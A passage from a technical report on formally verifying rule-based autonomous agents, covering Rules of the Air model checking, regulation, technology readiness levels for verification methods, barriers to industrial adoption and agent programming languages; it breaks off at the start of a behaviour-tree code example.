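The team left out rules about specific heights and distances, and rules that depend on likelihood or another pilot's intentions. They first checked a simple model in SPIN, then a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans in AJPF. Both the model and the agent satisfied the three rules.

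The rules about turning conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The team's formula for the aerodrome rule resolves this:

□((change_heading ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise ∧ ¬object_approaching) → ¬turn_right)

The rule as the team quotes it does not include the condition that no object is approaching. Adding that condition gives collision avoidance priority. Any pilot would probably agree with that priority, but it is still an interpretation of the law, and the regulator would have to approve it.

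In the later study *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked seven requirements from the Rules of the Air. They also checked others that experts had described in interviews as good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing and diverting when airspace closes. The checks exposed an error in one version of the agent, which the team traced and corrected.

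Three of the seven have the same formula:

□(B intruder → ♢ B emergency_avoid)

The formula means that if the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to its avoidance mode. The three rules require a pilot to turn right, to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. Webster and colleagues argue that one formula covers all three rules because the agent can only switch modes, and the planner then works out the turn. That is a fair account of the agent, but a certifier would need further evidence that the sensor detects the other aircraft, that the planner's route goes to the right, and that the aircraft follows that route in time. When the team checked the formula, they assumed that the sensors are always accurate.

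The formula about weather is stricter than the rule it represents. The rule forbids starting a flight to certain aerodromes if the pilot can't contact them by radio and the forecast there is bad. As printed, the formula requires an agent that once believes both conditions hold to wait at the ramp forever, even if the weather improves. The agent passed, so either it never reconsiders or the check never included an improvement in the weather, and an operator would want to know which.

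The team used a flight simulator to study the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures. They flew the aircraft with one other aircraft approaching head-on at a constant altitude. They recorded the headings before, during and after the avoidance manoeuvre, and the time between the two turns, and used these to build an environment model with positions, headings and speeds. In this model, the agent acquires the belief `separation_unsafe` exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet, so the requirement □¬B separation_unsafe applies to the modelled distance as well as the agent's belief.

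AJPF checked this requirement for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, which gives 1,001 cases. Webster and colleagues concede that their first version, which used a single range, could look like a test, but reply that the model checker examines every step of the run against a formal requirement. Even with 1,001 ranges, the check is closer to systematic testing than the earlier proofs are. It doesn't cover an aircraft that climbs, one that approaches from the side, or two at once, and the agent contained only the plans it needed for this manoeuvre. The simulator mainly gave the environment model numbers that somebody could check. Before a regulator relied on them, someone would have to compare the simulator with a real aircraft.

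### Why a pilot's rules are not a pilot

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares these studies to checking that a human pilot obeys the Rules of the Air. An examiner would require more than that, and would also assume a great deal without testing it. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody tests whether a pilot would notice a wing coming off, wants to survive, or knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They describe a flight on which an exploding engine set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. An agent with a correct plan for each alert might not have recognised their common cause.

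Good pilots also break rules when following them would endanger people. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a failing unmanned aircraft that can either stay inside its permitted area and crash among people, or leave that area and come down where nobody lives. Its remote pilot should tell air traffic control and leave the area.

They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers to separate these abilities:

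| Layer | What it does | Example | What regulators would have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings | An autopilot holding a heading | Standard interfaces to the surroundings |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in ordinary situations | An agent that obeys the Rules of the Air | The rules in a logical form |
| Principles | Decides what to do when no rule fits or a rule should give way | A pilot who leaves the permitted area to protect people | Principles and an order of priority among them |

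To find the requirements for a system, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with the licence that a human needs for the same job. An engineer lists what the licence tests, what examiners assume without testing, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and which assumptions about the user are built into the controls. Each item then needs a form of assessment that suits software. A written exam, for instance, shows little because a program could store every answer without being able to apply any. Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to say how much work a system must handle, because an automated air traffic controller could otherwise keep aircraft apart by grounding them all.

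The layers show a certifier which kind of evidence belongs where, but they complicate the proofs about rules. If the top layer may override a rule, "the aircraft never leaves the permitted area" is no longer true of the whole agent. The requirement has to become something like

□(A leave_area → B emergency)

An agent that declares emergencies too readily would satisfy this formula. Someone must therefore specify and check when the agent may believe there is an emergency, the judgement that nobody had written down for human pilots. The early version of the framework describes checking the rules layer as necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft. Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, likewise found no clear path for certifying software that makes a qualified pilot's decisions. They proposed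 a preliminary approach for one such decision, choosing a landing site.

### Standards and law for autonomous machines

Fisher and colleagues identify a general difficulty with existing standards, which often assume that engineers can list every hazard in advance and that the list won't change while the system is in use. A fixed set of rules helps because the agent won't learn new behaviour, but its surroundings can still present hazards that nobody listed.

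Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to make its own safety case. For computer-based safety systems, it looks for evidence of good development practice and, separately, for independent checks of the finished system. A proof about an agent could contribute to either kind of evidence but would not replace the other. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations on artificial intelligence, which start from established safety engineering principles and do not create a separate approval route.

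**IEEE 7009** is a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The IEEE, an engineering association, approved the project in 2017 and published the standard in 2024. The standard is most relevant to what a machine does after a fault or a monitor's alarm. Compliance is voluntary and is not certification.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An agent with fixed rules falls outside that category, which gives manufacturers a reason to prefer one. Machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and must be able to record their software's safety-related decisions. A BDI agent suits both requirements fairly well, because an engineer can check in AJPF that it never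 orders a move outside the permitted space, and its beliefs and plans make a readable record. However, the regulation concerns where the machine actually goes, so the check on orders would be only part of the evidence.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers every BDI agent. Its introductory text excludes software that only executes operations automatically under rules people have defined, but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. Programmers write all of a Gwendolen agent's plans, yet the agent may also infer new beliefs from those it has. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the main duties now start later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, 2 August 2028.

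Neither EU law specifies how much a formal proof counts towards compliance. Technical standards are often easier to formalise than laws because they contain numbers. A distance in metres, for example, is much easier to monitor than a duty to take "all possible measures". Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a person against limits derived from standards for collaborative robots.

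None of the agent-verification studies described so far reports a certified product that relied on a proof about an agent program. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that no industrial-strength system yet operated at the rules layer, and in June 2026 Farrell and colleagues still described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Manufacturers don't usually publish the evidence they give to certifiers, so such a product may exist without a published account.

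## Applying technology readiness levels to agent verification

With no certified product to examine, a funder or buyer has to judge from research results how close agent verification is to routine use. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are the usual scale for such judgements. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher devised the first version, with seven levels, in 1974. NASA's scale had nine levels by 1995, and an international standard, ISO 16290, followed in 2013.

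### What each level requires

ISO 16290 is mainly about space hardware. *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), a handbook from the European space standards body ECSS, explains how to apply the ISO levels to software. The last column below summarizes the handbook's requirements for software tools, the category that includes model checkers.

| TRL | ISO 16290, in brief | For a software tool |
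|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | An algorithm on paper |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Single algorithms tried on synthetic data |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | A prototype with the main functions |
| 4 | Working component in a laboratory | An alpha version with all intended uses, a user manual and partial checks |
| 5 | Critical functions shown in a relevant environment, possibly at reduced scale | A beta version with full documentation and user support |
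| 6 | Critical functions shown in a relevant environment on a representative model | A product release, checked for its whole intended scope |
| 7 | Performance shown for the operational environment | Success in a pilot case that represents the intended project |
| 8 | Actual system complete and accepted for flight | Success in an operational project |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operation | Success in at least one mission, with all anomalies resolved |

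In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, software components can be separate at level 3, but the critical ones must work together at level 4. For level 4, developers must also define the relevant environment in writing and show that test results agree with their predictions. The two-rule robot would be at level 3 while its program runs on invented perceptions. It could reach level 4 once the program uses reports from real sensor software to stop a real robot in a laboratory.

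The main change from level 5 to level 6 is scale. ISO allows reduced or incomplete test models at level 5, but at level 6 it requires a model that represents the final design in form, fit and function. For software, NASA requires prototypes that work on full-scale, realistic problems. Verification can fail at this step, as it did when AJPF could not check the platooning program with the procedures needed on real roads for handling late messages.

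A prototype becomes the product between levels 7 and 8. At level 7, NASA allows limited documentation and requires only that developers have removed most bugs. At level 8, it requires thorough debugging, complete documentation, and finished verification and validation. For level 8, ISO requires the flight unit itself to be installed in the final system and accepted for flight. ECSS adds that testing alone isn't sufficient evidence for either level.

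A readiness level is ambiguous unless the assessor names the scale. According to ECSS, ISO's levels 6 and 7 correspond to levels 5 and 6 on NASA's 1995 scale, and ISO has no equivalent of the 1995 level 7, a prototype demonstrated in space. NASA's current table is also inconsistent about level 6, because the title refers to an operational environment but the description refers to a relevant one.

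### Rating the method and rating the machine

"Verified agents are at TRL 5" could describe the verification method or the robot, and the two can be several levels apart. The Remote Agent controlled a spacecraft in flight, which fits NASA's level 7. The verification before the flight used a hand-built model of one part of its executive, which fits level 3 or 4. SPIN, the checker that searched the model, was already an established tool for communication protocols, so its own level was higher still. (These levels are inferences from the published descriptions.)

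A verification tool can also be more mature than the agent it is used to verify. Dafny and FDR4 were well developed when researchers applied them to the Curiosity patrol agent, but the agent ran only in simulation, and using mature tools did not make it any readier for Mars.

ECSS distinguishes tools, such as AJPF, from building blocks, such as a Gwendolen interpreter or a runtime monitor, which become part of the finished system.

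Driving a verified robot through a nuclear store tests the robot, including its interpreter and monitors, but reveals little about the model checker used to verify it. A model checker's relevant environment is an engineering project with deadlines, changing code and users who did not write the tool. AJPF might therefore move from level 4 to level 7 after one realistic pilot project by an outside company, but not after a hundred successful drives.

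### Published ratings

Published ratings of agent verification are hard to find. The EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation lists an Imperial College London toolkit for model checking autonomous systems at TRL 5. One of the toolkit's three methods automatically builds a simplified model of a complex system. Another derives guarantees for swarms of millions of agents by analysing two or three, and the third checks attributes such as beliefs and intentions.

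The listing names the inventor, Alessio Lomuscio, but not who assigned the level, which scale they used or what evidence they had. A flyer from Imperial's technology-transfer company, also hosted by the EU-Japan Centre, describes the same toolkit without giving a level. The level may have come from the university or the Centre. Either way, it lacks the independent assessment that ECSS recommends, led by someone with no part in the development.

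Both documents cite a proof of concept in autonomous submarines. Lomuscio also led the development of MCMAS, which researchers had applied to autonomous underwater vehicles, so the proof of concept may be that work. But a proof of concept is the milestone for level 3. At level 5, ECSS would expect documentation to a recognised standard, user support and tests of robustness on representative hardware. Neither document shows that the toolkit meets those conditions, though it may.

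The toolkit also needs tailoring to each application, according to the listing. Under ECSS's guidelines, a tool keeps its level if the user only changes its settings. If someone changes its code, the old level no longer applies, and the modified tool probably drops to level 4 or 5. A buyer would need to know whether tailoring the toolkit means changing its settings or its code.

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) groups industrial agents built on large pretrained models into research (TRL 1–3), development (4–6) and deployment (7–9), but it rates the agents rather than their verification. It includes only publications with a concrete application, implementation or case study, which tends to exclude the least mature work. *Agent Programming for Industrial Applications* (Matoso, Lampert and colleagues, 2020) studies the maturity of agent technology in two oil and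 gas scenarios. The funder's record of the project behind MCAPL, published by UKRI, reports later collaboration with industry and work on aircraft certification. This shows outside interest, but not that a company used AJPF on a product.

### A rating from the published record

The levels in the table below are inferences from published studies, not published ratings. They describe each approach as applied to rule-based agents, so a checker that is routinely used in other fields can have a low level here.

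| Approach | Worked examples (TRL 3) | Integrated software, in a laboratory or simulation (TRL 4) | Representative project or setting (TRL 5–6) | Operational use (TRL 7–9) | Inferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking agent programs in AJPF | Rescue robots, cruise control | Satellite agents, simulated Mars rover | None reported | None reported | 4 |
| Translating agents for other checkers | Encodings of CAN programs | Care-O-bot's rules | Remote Agent's executive, pylon drone's rules | None reported | 4–5 |
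| Proof assistants | GOAL agents, market mediator | None reported for a robot | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Monitors for environment assumptions | Cruise control | Simulated rover, part of a fire-fighting drone | Debris-removal testbed, in part | None reported | 4–5 |
| Contracts that join several proofs | Car platoon | Search and inspection rovers | None reported | None reported | 3–4 |
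| Verified rule-based supervisors | Rules for single tool calls | Nuclear robot in a laboratory, software agents on benchmarks | None reported | None reported | 4 |

The satellite study is the best argument for placing AJPF higher, because the check exposed missing plans in agents that already worked. However, people who helped develop AJPF carried out the study. The tool also crashed or ran out of memory on some of the larger problems in later studies, so its robustness across its intended scope is still in doubt. Level 4 seems fair, although a generous assessor might choose 5.

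Translation gets part of the way to level 5 because researchers applied it to software from real projects. The Remote Agent's executive was under development for a mission, and the drone's rules were already running on a commercial aircraft. Other work in this row is less mature. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues set out to assess feasibility, first with a basic control system in SPIN and then with a version with probabilities, which puts the study at level 3.

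The debris-removal trials tested monitors with a physical arm and gripper, which is more demanding than simulation. But a testbed on the ground can't fully reproduce a tumbling object in orbit, and the team had injected the faults. ROSMonitoring's reordering feature also introduced a risk of deadlock, which a product release would need to remove.

Proof assistants arguably give the strongest guarantees but have the lowest technology readiness level, because no published trial connects their proofs to a working robot.

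In a wider 2022 review, *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz narrowed 10,735 search results to 195 studies and also found "very limited evidence of industrial applicability". They included only studies with at least some evidence of applicability or effectiveness, which should, if anything, have favoured mature methods. The review covers testing and simulation as well as formal verification, and it predates the latest work on supervisors. Farrell and colleagues likewise write in their 2026 report that academics know techniques for some present challenges, but that these techniques have not become regular practice.

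### Why trains and aircraft are further ahead

Formal methods have reached level 9 in other fields. Engineers used the B method to develop safety-critical software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. The method starts from a mathematical specification and requires proofs that each more detailed version still satisfies it. Signalling companies use model checkers and related tools on interlockings, the systems that stop signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. In aviation, Airbus has used the analyser Astrée to prove that flight-control software is free of certain run-time errors, such as division by zero. The EU-Japan Centre's flyer describes symbolic model checking, the technique NuSMV uses, as mature for computer chips, communication protocols and autopilots.

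An interlocking has a lot in common with a rule-based agent. It takes true-or-false inputs, applies rules and issues commands, and an engineer can state a typical requirement in a short formula:

□¬(green_north ∧ green_east)

This means that the north and east signals, which lead onto the same stretch of track, never show green together. The pylon drone's rules have the same general form, which helps explain why NuSMV checked them in under a second. At this level, the maturity of railway methods does partly carry over to agent verification.

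The inputs are harder to transfer. In a traditional track circuit, a small current runs through the rails and a train short-circuits it. A broken wire also interrupts the signal, so the system treats the track as occupied. By design, most failures produce the safe reading. A robot's camera is not designed this way, and when it fails, the agent does not form the belief `obstacle`.

Stopping is also usually safe for a train, and the track limits where it can go. Signalling engineers have refined their principles over more than a century and can reuse much of the same proof at many stations. A robot in a house or a disaster area, however, encounters objects that nobody listed in advance, and each new robot may need new requirements. Farrell and colleagues add that existing modelling languages have worked well for hardware and conventional software but often can't express all the behaviour that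 autonomous systems need.

Avionics software is also easier to analyse than most agent programs because it typically avoids allocating memory while it runs and has fixed limits on its loops. A Gwendolen agent runs on an interpreter and a Java virtual machine, and its lists of beliefs and intentions grow and shrink. A proof technique that works on compiled flight-control code therefore doesn't automatically apply to the agent.

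ECSS's guidelines assign a level to a technology in a particular environment, so a technology at level 9 in one application may fall as far as level 4 in another. The NuSMV check of the drone is a plausible example, because NuSMV had a long industrial record but was being used for a new task, and the connection between its model and the drone's surroundings was untested.

### Demonstration and strength of proof

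TRLs measure how completely a technology has been demonstrated and in what setting. In NASA's table, analytical results can count as evidence at level 3, but the criteria for levels 4 to 8 require documented test performance. An agent that nobody has put on a robot therefore stays at level 3 even with a machine-checked proof about every possible run, while an agent with no proof can reach level 7 by performing well in the field.

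The scale also doesn't measure whether a proof was meaningful. The Safe-ROS robot's successful stops in the laboratory would support a higher level for the system even if the AJPF check had been vacuous because no run included a simulated obstacle. An assessor who looked only at the trials would have no reason to inspect the environment model.

NASA arguably never meant the scale to measure correctness, which engineers establish separately, so a TRL can't show whether a method is ready for safety-critical use. ECSS explicitly treats software criticality, which depends on the consequences of failure, as independent of the TRL. If a building block has reached level 6 for a less critical use, developers must re-engineer it before they use it in something more critical. For example, an agent interpreter that had worked for years in robot vacuum cleaners would still lack the evidence needed for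 an aircraft.

GAO's guide also notes that there is no widely accepted process for assessing readiness, and that scientists, programme managers and systems engineers can reach different results because they approach the question differently. It reports that some agencies have questioned the value of the assessments or now use them less. GAO still recommends them, but adds that they don't measure risk. They identify gaps in the evidence that a separate risk assessment can examine.

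The TRL scale also doesn't account for the work needed to re-evaluate an agent after a change. If engineers alter a plan in a verified agent, field results for the old program don't show how the new one will behave. AJPF may be able to check the new program in minutes or hours, whereas repeating a field trial could take months, which is a major practical advantage of verification.

### What counts as a relevant environment

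ECSS defines a relevant environment as the "minimum subset of the operational environment" needed to demonstrate a technology's critical functions. For a radio amplifier on a satellite, engineers can list the conditions that matter, such as temperature, vacuum, vibration and radiation, and reproduce them in a test chamber.

The conditions that matter for an agent are the situations it encounters, and the dangerous ones may be those that nobody thought of. The satellite agents worked in simulation and in the laboratory, but failed when AJPF supplied a report of a broken thruster just after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. The laboratory had suitable hardware and realistic disturbances but did not include that sequence of events, so it is unclear whether it was a relevant environment.

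*An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021) lists some common substitutes for real settings: a desert for the surface of Mars, a tank with erratic currents for the sea, and a room with obstacles and a radiation source for a nuclear site. It recommends stating which aspects of the real setting the substitute reproduces well, less realistically or not at all. Failures can also be imitated. For example, if radiation would slowly degrade a sensor on site, software can imitate that effect in the laboratory.

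A verified agent has an advantage here because its environment model already defines which perceptions the proof allows. The structured cruise-control model allowed 10 combinations of perceptions. A test team could record how many of those 10 occurred on the road, and whether any of the 6 excluded combinations did. Sequences are harder to cover, since 10 combinations give up to 1,000 sequences of three steps. This record would still be more informative than calling the test environment "relevant", and a runtime monitor could collect much of it automatically.

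Limiting the setting also makes the problem easier. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems are substantially constrained in their surroundings, the people they deal with or their functions. Their example is a robot that maintains a fenced solar farm. Engineers call the permitted conditions an operational design domain. A readiness level for this robot would have a definite meaning if the assessor stated that domain, but it would not apply to the same robot in a public park.

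### Integration and system readiness

ECSS's version of the scale partly accounts for integration. Higher levels require more complete assemblies, and a system can reach a level only if all its parts have reached it. This rule limits the rating of many verified robots. *JS-son* (2020), which introduces a JavaScript library for programming agents, states that academic agent-programming tools aren't mature enough for industrial adoption. A robot whose decisions depend on such a tool can't reach level 8, even if its motors and sensors have.

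Two parts at level 8 may still not work together. For example, a reliable battery monitor might give its warning too late for the agent to reach the charger. In the 2000s, Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed separate integration readiness levels for the connections between technologies. A low level means engineers have identified the interface, and the highest means the connection has worked successfully in operation.

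They combined both kinds of level into a system readiness level. For a robot with two components, let T₁ and T₂ be their TRLs and I the integration level of the connection between them, each divided by 9. In the usual formula, which counts each component's integration with itself as perfect, the system's score is

S = (1 + I)(T₁ + T₂)/4

A robot with an agent at TRL 4, a motor controller at TRL 9 and an integration level of 3 scores about 0.48. A second robot with both components at TRL 6 and the same integration level scores about 0.44. The first robot scores higher, although its agent has worked only in a laboratory, because the formula lets a very mature motor controller compensate for an immature agent. Under ECSS's rule, the first robot could be no higher than level 4, while the second could reach level 6.

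The formula also treats the levels as quantities, so going from 3 to 4 counts as much as going from 8 to 9. ECSS warns that the time and effort needed to move from one level to the next vary and are not linear. Edouard Kujawski raised a similar objection in a 2013 critique of system readiness levels. A list of the individual connections' levels is still useful. For a verified agent, the most important entries would be the connections from the sensor software to the beliefs and from the commands to the motors.

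### Scales adapted for learning and autonomy

In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues published *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, which adapts the scale to software that learns from data. The adapted scale runs from 0 to 9, and a review at each level decides whether the work can move on. A document called a TRL card accompanies the technology and records information such as its requirements, data, tests and known risks. Projects can also move back down. If engineers find a problem with the training data during integration, for example, they return to an earlier level instead of patching the product.

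This suits the neural network that supplies a robot's beliefs better than it suits the agent, which has no training data, but the card and the planned route back would help with both. When AJPF finds a counterexample, engineers often have to return to the requirements or the environment model, and a card could record which assumptions changed. On the ordinary scale, such a discovery looks like a delay, although it may be the best evidence that the method works.

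*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) goes further by assessing the readiness of autonomous space systems and trust in them separately. A proof about an agent could then raise trust in it before it has flown, while a successful flight would raise its readiness. However, trust is harder to assess than the environment in which a system was tested, and people may trust a system for bad reasons.

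At Farrell and colleagues' workshop, one group scored the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including openness of the environment, risk, complexity of perception and how quickly a person might have to take over. All the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk, but the take-over scores ranged from 1 to 5. The group suggested scoring verification techniques on the same characteristics and comparing the results with the case studies' scores. The group acknowledged that its scores were subjective, but such scores can show that a technique suits one robot and not another, which a single readiness level can't do.

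### A scale for verification methods

A scale for verification methods would need to record what was proved, about which software and under which assumptions, alongside where the method has been used. The Remote Agent and satellite studies both fall around level 4 or 5, but they provide quite different evidence:

| Question | SPIN on the Remote Agent, 1997 | AJPF on the satellite agents |
|---|---|---|
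| What did the search cover? | A hand-built model of part of the executive | The agent program itself, with simulated perceptions |
| Why should the result hold for the real software? | Engineers judged the simplifications reasonable | The checked program is the one that runs, if the interpreter is the same |
| What did it find? | Five errors | Several missing plans |
| Who did the work? | A NASA group that had not developed SPIN | A team that included AJPF's developers |
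| What happens after a code change? | Someone has to revise the model | The tool can check the new program directly |
| How long did the search take? | Typically 20 seconds or less | 10 seconds to 79 minutes per requirement |

AJPF is more closely connected to the running software, but there is better evidence for SPIN that people other than its developers can use it. A developer who wants to raise AJPF's readiness level would therefore look for an outside user. A developer who relies on a hand-built model would try to show that the model matches the code.

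The scale should also require a test of whether a method detects faults. An independent team could plant known errors in a set of agents, such as missing plans and guards that are too weak, and count how many the verifiers find without being told what to look for. The weekend exercise on the Remote Agent's flight error was similar, but it involved only one error, and people recognised the pattern. If a method found 45 out of 50 planted faults, engineers could examine the five it missed and find out whether the tool, the requirements or the environment model was responsible.

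At the higher levels, the scale should require that engineers who did not develop the method have used it in a project, and then that a certifier has accepted its results as evidence for a stated claim. Tool qualification would supply part of that evidence. Each entry should also give the size of the problem, because a method that is ready for an agent with ten plans may be unusable for one with a thousand.

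## Whether tools, languages or methodology hold deployment back

A verification method gets a low readiness level if nobody has demonstrated it in use, whatever the reason. Three explanations are common. The tools may be too slow or fragile, robot engineers may program decisions in languages that verifiers can't handle, or the field may lack a methodology for deriving the right property to verify from a hazard and for using a proof to get approval. One way to compare these obstacles is to ask which machines could go into service if each one alone were removed.

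### What engineers and experts say

Surveys about formal methods in general give some indication of what holds deployment back. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people at nine US aerospace organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. A major theme of their answers was the need to train the existing workforce. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), by Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler, found that professionals who work on critical software increasingly intended to use formal methods, but viewed their ease of use more negatively than positively. Experienced respondents were more likely to rate the difficulties as high. According to *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), the 2018 survey had 216 respondents, who were inclined to use formal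 methods if they had enough training and tool support.

The Bosch study also lists a 2020 survey with 130 participants, most of them experts in formal methods. They could choose up to 12 factors that limit adoption by industry. These are some of the results:

| Limiting factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
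| Formal methods do not fit properly into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Formal methods do not fit properly into standard certification processes | 46.9% |
| They cost too much, with no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

The same experts could name up to four priorities for researchers. Of the 130, 70.0% chose more efficient verification algorithms and 68.5% chose more usable tools, but only 31.5% chose better languages.

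These answers suggest that skills, tools and process hold deployment back more than languages do, but the samples are biased. The aerospace survey selected people and organisations with experience of formal methods or a known interest in them. Specialists may also be quicker to blame engineers' training than their own methods. None of the surveys was specifically about rule-based agents, and all were done before language models could write useful proofs.

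### Tools: upkeep, speed and connections

AJPF ran out of memory on the Curiosity agent until the team restricted the agent's environment, and it couldn't handle the platoon's procedures for late messages. Upkeep is also a concern because AJPF depends on Java PathFinder. Whenever Java changes, somebody has to update Java PathFinder and then adapt AJPF to the new version. In the review by Araujo and colleagues, the most widely used verification tools were well-established model checkers such as PRISM and UPPAAL, which suggests that researchers prefer tools with a long record of maintenance.

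Connections to robot software also go out of date. In November 2024, ROSMonitoring's feature for restoring message order worked only with ROS1. Support for the last release of ROS1 ended in May 2025, so a company that adopted the feature on publication would have had about six months of support left.

The 130 experts disagreed about who should do this maintenance. Of them, 36.2% thought academics should build only prototypes and leave professional tools to industry, while 38.5% thought universities should do the work because the market was too small for most companies. The market for checking BDI programs is even smaller, so companies and universities could easily leave the work to each other.

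Simulation has a similar gap. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, argue that developers have no general, practical way to run the same BDI program in a simulator and on the real machine. Some developers therefore maintain two versions of the code, which can diverge. The researchers' prototype connects a BDI framework, JaKtA, to a simulator, Alchemist, so that the same program can run in both settings. They also found that test results depend on how the simulator divides the reasoning cycle. For example, if it treats a whole cycle as a single instant, nothing can change between a drone's perception and its action. With real drones, another aircraft may move in between, so such a test can miss a collision.

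Verification tools already work for small agents, which is the best argument against the claim that tools hold deployment back. NuSMV checked the pylon drone's complete rules in under a second per requirement, and the Safe-ROS agent has only one plan, so slow checking is not holding back either machine.

### How much language models help

Language models could lower the cost of both tools and skills, because they can write proofs and formal specifications. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models a large set of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny benchmark, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so these figures are best treated as a minimum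 for the models of late 2026.

Language models did worse when they also had to write the specification. Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean that Zhe Ye and colleagues published in 2025, separately tests how well models write code, specifications and proofs. Only about half of the best model's specifications were correct and complete, and fewer than one in twenty of its proofs succeeded on the first attempt.

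If a model writes a bad proof, Lean rejects it and the model can try again, but the tools may prove a wrong specification without revealing the error. If half of a model's specifications were wrong and a reviewer corrected nine out of ten of those, one requirement in twenty would still be specified incorrectly. Assuming the errors are independent, a set of 28 requirements, like that of the inspection rover, would contain at least one mistake about 76% of the time. Newer models will make fewer errors, but someone will still have to check for those that remain.

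Both benchmarks test ordinary programs, not BDI agents. The closest evidence for explicit behavioural rules comes from work on supervisors. The traffic rules o1 wrote for AgentSpec worked less well than existing ones, and in Soteria people still corrected a model's draft specifications.

If every problem with tools were solved, the platooning team could check its procedures for late messages, and engineers could check much larger agents without help from AJPF's developers. A road authority would still want evidence about the sensors, the brakes and the driver who steers during the lane change. Better tools would make verification easier and more widely available, but they alone would probably not be enough to put any machine into service.

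### Four agent languages compared

Agent languages differ in how they select rules, and proofs depend on the selection method. A Gwendolen agent takes the first plan that applies, so the two-rule robot is correct if the obstacle rule comes first. In the original definition of GOAL, an agent may take any action that its rules allow. A direct translation of the same two rules would fail in either order, because the robot could follow the path while it believes there is an obstacle. The programmer would have to add a condition to the path rule.

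| Language | How the agent chooses | Verification support | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason | Events trigger plans, and programmers can replace the functions that choose between them | Translations of restricted versions for SPIN and JPF | Research, teaching and some robots |
| GOAL | Rules over beliefs and explicit goals select actions | A proof theory, proofs in Isabelle, an interpreter for AJPF, and model checking of the variant vGOAL | Research and teaching |
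| Gwendolen | The first applicable plan in the list | AJPF runs the actual program | Research on verified robots |
| Brahms | Prioritised rules start activities that take time | Translation into Promela for SPIN | Modelling people and machines at work |

Gwendolen has the closest link between proof and program, but Brahms, which was designed to model how people actually work, has the clearest record of operational use. From 2008, NASA's Mission Control used a Brahms system called OCAMS to take over routine file transfers to and from the International Space Station. This was office work and did not involve controlling a dangerous machine. Researchers published a formal semantics for Brahms only in 2011, so the lack of one had not prevented its use.

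Jason belongs to the AgentSpeak family, which Baiardi and colleagues describe as widely adopted among BDI programmers. This doesn't show how many robot engineers use a BDI language. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues mention BDI mission scripts for drones and BlueROV underwater vehicles, but these are research systems.

Some of the resistance may come from the way BDI languages organise programs. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026; full version of a 2020 abstract) describes two problems. First, a plan library is usually a flat collection, so the code doesn't show which plans belong to the same task. Second, when a change in beliefs triggers a plan directly, the resulting intention has no goal attached, so only the programmer knows its purpose. For example, a robot with a low battery goes to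 its charger to keep the charge above some level, but the program doesn't state that goal.

The second problem also affects verification. AJPF's operators G and I refer to goals, so an engineer can't use them to describe a reaction that has no goal, such as the Safe-ROS plan that the belief `too_close` triggers. Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan should serve an explicit goal and contain its own reactions to events. They implemented this in Jason and in ASTRA, another AgentSpeak language. Their approach also changes the reasoning cycle, because each intention can respond separately to the same event. If a drone has two tasks and its battery runs low, the reaction in one task might send it home while the reaction in the other tells it to land. A verifier would need a new interpreter and would have to check for such conflicts.

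### Behaviour trees and state machines

Many robot engineers use other notations. A state machine lists the robot's modes and the events that move it from one to another. A behaviour tree, which comes from computer games, arranges conditions and actions under nodes that control their order. The two-rule robot would look like this:

```
Fallback                        // try each line until one succeeds
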